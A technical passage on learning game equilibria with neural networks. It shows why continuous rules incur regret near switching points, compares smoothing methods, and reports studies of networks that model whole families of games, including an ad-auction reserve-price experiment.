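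The game also has a mixed equilibrium for x between −1 and 1, in which each firm chooses A with probability (1 − x)/2. This probability falls as A gets better, so the mixed equilibrium can't connect "always B" at low x to "always A" at high x. Any rule that gives an exact equilibrium for every x must therefore jump at some x.

Standard neural networks can't jump, because their outputs are continuous functions of their inputs. To find out what this costs, let p(x) be a continuous rule that gives both firms the same probability of choosing A. Against a firm that follows the rule, A pays on average

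g = p(x + 1) + (1 − p)(x − 1) = x + 2p − 1

and B pays 0. A firm that follows the rule earns pg. Its regret is therefore (1 − p)g if g is positive and −pg if g is negative. We can now show that regret is at least 1/8 for some x:

1. At x = −2, regret is at least 5/8 if p is 1/4 or more. At x = 2, it is at least 5/8 if p is 3/4 or less. A rule that avoids both has p below 1/4 at x = −2 and above 3/4 at x = 2.
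2. Since the rule is continuous, p must equal 1/4 at some point x₁ and 3/4 at some later point x₂.
3. If x₁ is zero or negative, then g = x₁ − 1/2 at that point, and regret is (1/2 − x₁)/4, which is at least 1/8.
4. If x₁ is positive, x₂ is positive too. There g = x₂ + 1/2, and regret is (x₂ + 1/2)/4, which is more than 1/8.

A rule that rises steeply enough from 0 to 1 around x = 0 comes as close to 1/8 as we like, so no better general bound is possible.

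Average regret can still be tiny. Suppose p rises in a straight line from 0 to 1 as x goes from −0.02 to 0.02, and x is spread evenly between −2 and 2. Only 1% of the games fall in the steep part, and average regret is below 0.001. Networks can therefore do very well on average but badly near the points where they switch. But steeper rules require a more varied class of networks, which raises N(r) in the PAC bound. Duan and colleagues leave open whether any class of limited complexity can bring expected regret to zero.

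Some jumps do little harm. In an example from the same paper, one player always prefers the same action, and the other chooses between a payoff of 0.5 and one slightly below or above it. The exact equilibrium switches as soon as the second payoff passes 0.5. At that point the player is indifferent between the two actions, so a network that switches gradually loses almost no payoff. The two firms have a harder problem because each firm's best choice depends on the other's, and they have to switch together.

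### Smoothing the jump

One way to make the solution continuous is regularisation, which changes the game slightly so that players never respond too sharply to a difference in payoffs. In a quantal response equilibrium, a common version of this idea, each firm chooses A with probability

p = 1/(1 + e^(−g/τ))

where τ controls how random its choices are. *What game are we playing?* (2018) uses quantal responses to pass gradients through the solution of a game. Its network predicts payoffs from features of a situation, so it can compute strategies for situations it has not met before. The paper concentrates on zero-sum games, where the quantal response equilibrium is unique for every positive τ.

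The two firms' game isn't zero-sum, and a little randomness is not enough. If τ is below 1/2, there are several solutions around x = 0, and any rule for choosing one still has to jump. At τ = 1/2, each x has a single solution, which changes continuously with x, but the randomness now makes the firms err. At x = 0.08, for example, each chooses A with probability 0.79, although always choosing A would earn 0.14 more. This loss is slightly above the minimum of 1/8.

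Thoma and colleagues instead avoid jumps by allowing a small tolerance, ε, in their correlated equilibria. They choose the most random recommendations that meet the equilibrium conditions to within ε. In the game between the two firms, ε has to be positive to prevent a jump. If ε = 0 and x is just below 1, the signal recommends A to both firms about half the time and B to both otherwise. Once x passes 1, A is always better, so the signal has to recommend it every time.

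With a tolerance of 0.01, the signal can phase out B gradually. At x = 1.1, a firm told to choose B would gain 0.1 by disobeying, so the signal can recommend B to both firms 10% of the time while keeping the average gain at 0.01. At x = 1.2, it can do so 5% of the time.

This solution needs a mediator and firms that obey the mediator even when they could do slightly better by disobeying. The firms can also earn less under it. At x = 1, each firm earns about 1 on average, but both would earn 2 if they always chose A.

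### Models of whole families of games

A payoff model can avoid the problem, because payoffs often change smoothly even where the equilibrium jumps. In the two firms' game, the payoffs of A are linear in x. An analyst could fit them to simulations with x between −0.5 and 0.5, predict the payoffs at x = 2, and use an ordinary solver to find that A is always better. She has to run the solver again for each x, but she doesn't need new simulations to get a prediction.

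*Learning Parameterized Families of Games* (Gatchel and Wiedenbeck, 2023) applies this idea to the deviation-payoff network of Sokota and colleagues. It adds an input that describes the game, such as the number of players, so that one network covers the whole family of games.

One such network predicted payoffs more accurately than 11 separate networks, each trained for a different number of players from 90 to 100. Both approaches used the same simulations. With 55,000 samples in total, for example, the single network learned from all of them and each separate network learned from 5,000. The separate networks came close to the single network's accuracy only when each had almost as much data as it had in total.

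Widening the range from 10 players to 50, with the same amount of data, made no notable difference. The single network also performed better when the analysts varied a number that controls which strategies affect each other's payoffs, even over nearly its full range. Simulating more games near the candidate equilibria then made the predicted regrets more accurate, as it had for a single game.

One of their examples shows why it helps to cover a whole range. In a family with 50 to 100 players, the equilibrium that the solver found changed considerably between 50 and 75 players. An analyst who modelled only games with 50, 75 and 100 players would have missed this. The solver was much less accurate in some games than its average suggests, since regret averaged 0.03 across the family but reached 0.15. All of these tests used artificial games and stayed within the range used for training.

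*Learning Bayesian Game Families, with Application to Mechanism Design* (2026), by Madelyn Gatchel and Michael Wellman, goes outside that range. It studies an auction in which five advertisers compete for four places on a search page. Each advertiser has a private value per click and a quality score. After a first round of bids, the advertisers see the provisional result and can try to change their bids, but a change may arrive too late. The ten strategies differ in how far below her value an advertiser bids and whether she tries to change her bid.

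The seller sets a reserve, the minimum for an advertiser's bid multiplied by her quality score. Gatchel and Wellman trained networks on reserves up to 8 and tested them on reserves up to 15. One kind of network predicts payoffs averaged over all types. The other also takes the deviating advertiser's value and quality as inputs, and the program then averages its predictions over at least 1,000 random types. Both learned from the same million simulator queries.

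Knowing the type helps because a higher reserve affects some advertisers much more than others. An advertiser with a value of 20 and a quality of 0.5 can reach at most 10, so a reserve of 12 shuts her out, while one with the same value and a quality of 0.8 can reach 16. Roughly 32% of advertisers can meet a reserve of 8, but only 9% can meet a reserve of 15. A network that takes types as input has already been trained on many advertisers just above and just below the reserve, while one that takes only averages must extrapolate how those averages change beyond a reserve of 8.

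For each reserve, the solver looked for mixtures with a predicted regret of at most 0.01, and the simulator then checked them. The table shows averages over six networks of each kind:

| | Averaged over types | Conditioned on own type |
|---|---|---|
| Reserves up to 8: candidates that failed the check | 1.6% | 1.5% |
| Reserves above 8: candidates that failed the check | 43.7% | 1.9% |
| Reserves above 8: solver runs stopped by all-zero predictions | 8.7% | 0% |
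| Reserves above 8: number of the 140 tested with no confirmed equilibrium | 69 | 2 |

Up to a reserve of 8, the two kinds were about equally accurate. Above 8, the averaged networks' estimates of regret were off by about 0.01, which is as large as the tolerance.

The advantage of type-conditioned networks over averaged ones depends on the training range. When Gatchel and Wellman cut off the training data at a reserve of 6 or 7, the type-conditioned networks extrapolated well. With a cut-off of 4 or 5, they did no better than the averaged ones, and with a cut-off of 3 or less, both quickly became inaccurate. Lower cut-offs also left less training data, and the networks used settings chosen for the full set, so the range may not be the only cause.

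The seller's best reserve lies on a revenue plateau between about 6 and 8. The averaged networks left so many gaps above 8 that there could have been a second peak near 11. The type-conditioned networks ruled out that peak. A search with five random starts that tried only 30% to 50% of the reserves lost less than 2.25% of the revenue that a full search found.

The revenue predictions still depend on which equilibrium the solver finds. It sometimes found different equilibria for neighbouring reserve prices, so Gatchel and Wellman ran it from several starting points and averaged revenue over all confirmed equilibria. They also recommend training several networks, because each may lead to different equilibria.

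A model of this kind covers only changes that its inputs describe. The reserve is an input here, so the model covers changes to it. A new payment rule would need new simulations, and so would a bidding strategy that no combination of the ten could produce.

The type-conditioned network can, however, be used to find combinations of strategies. Gatchel and Wellman divided advertisers into five equal groups by value times quality and used the network to pick the best of the ten strategies for each group. In the simulator, an advertiser in an equilibrium that had passed the earlier check could gain more than 0.01 by switching to one of these combined rules. Those equilibria therefore no longer met the tolerance once such rules were allowed, and finding new equilibria would require adding the rules to the model.
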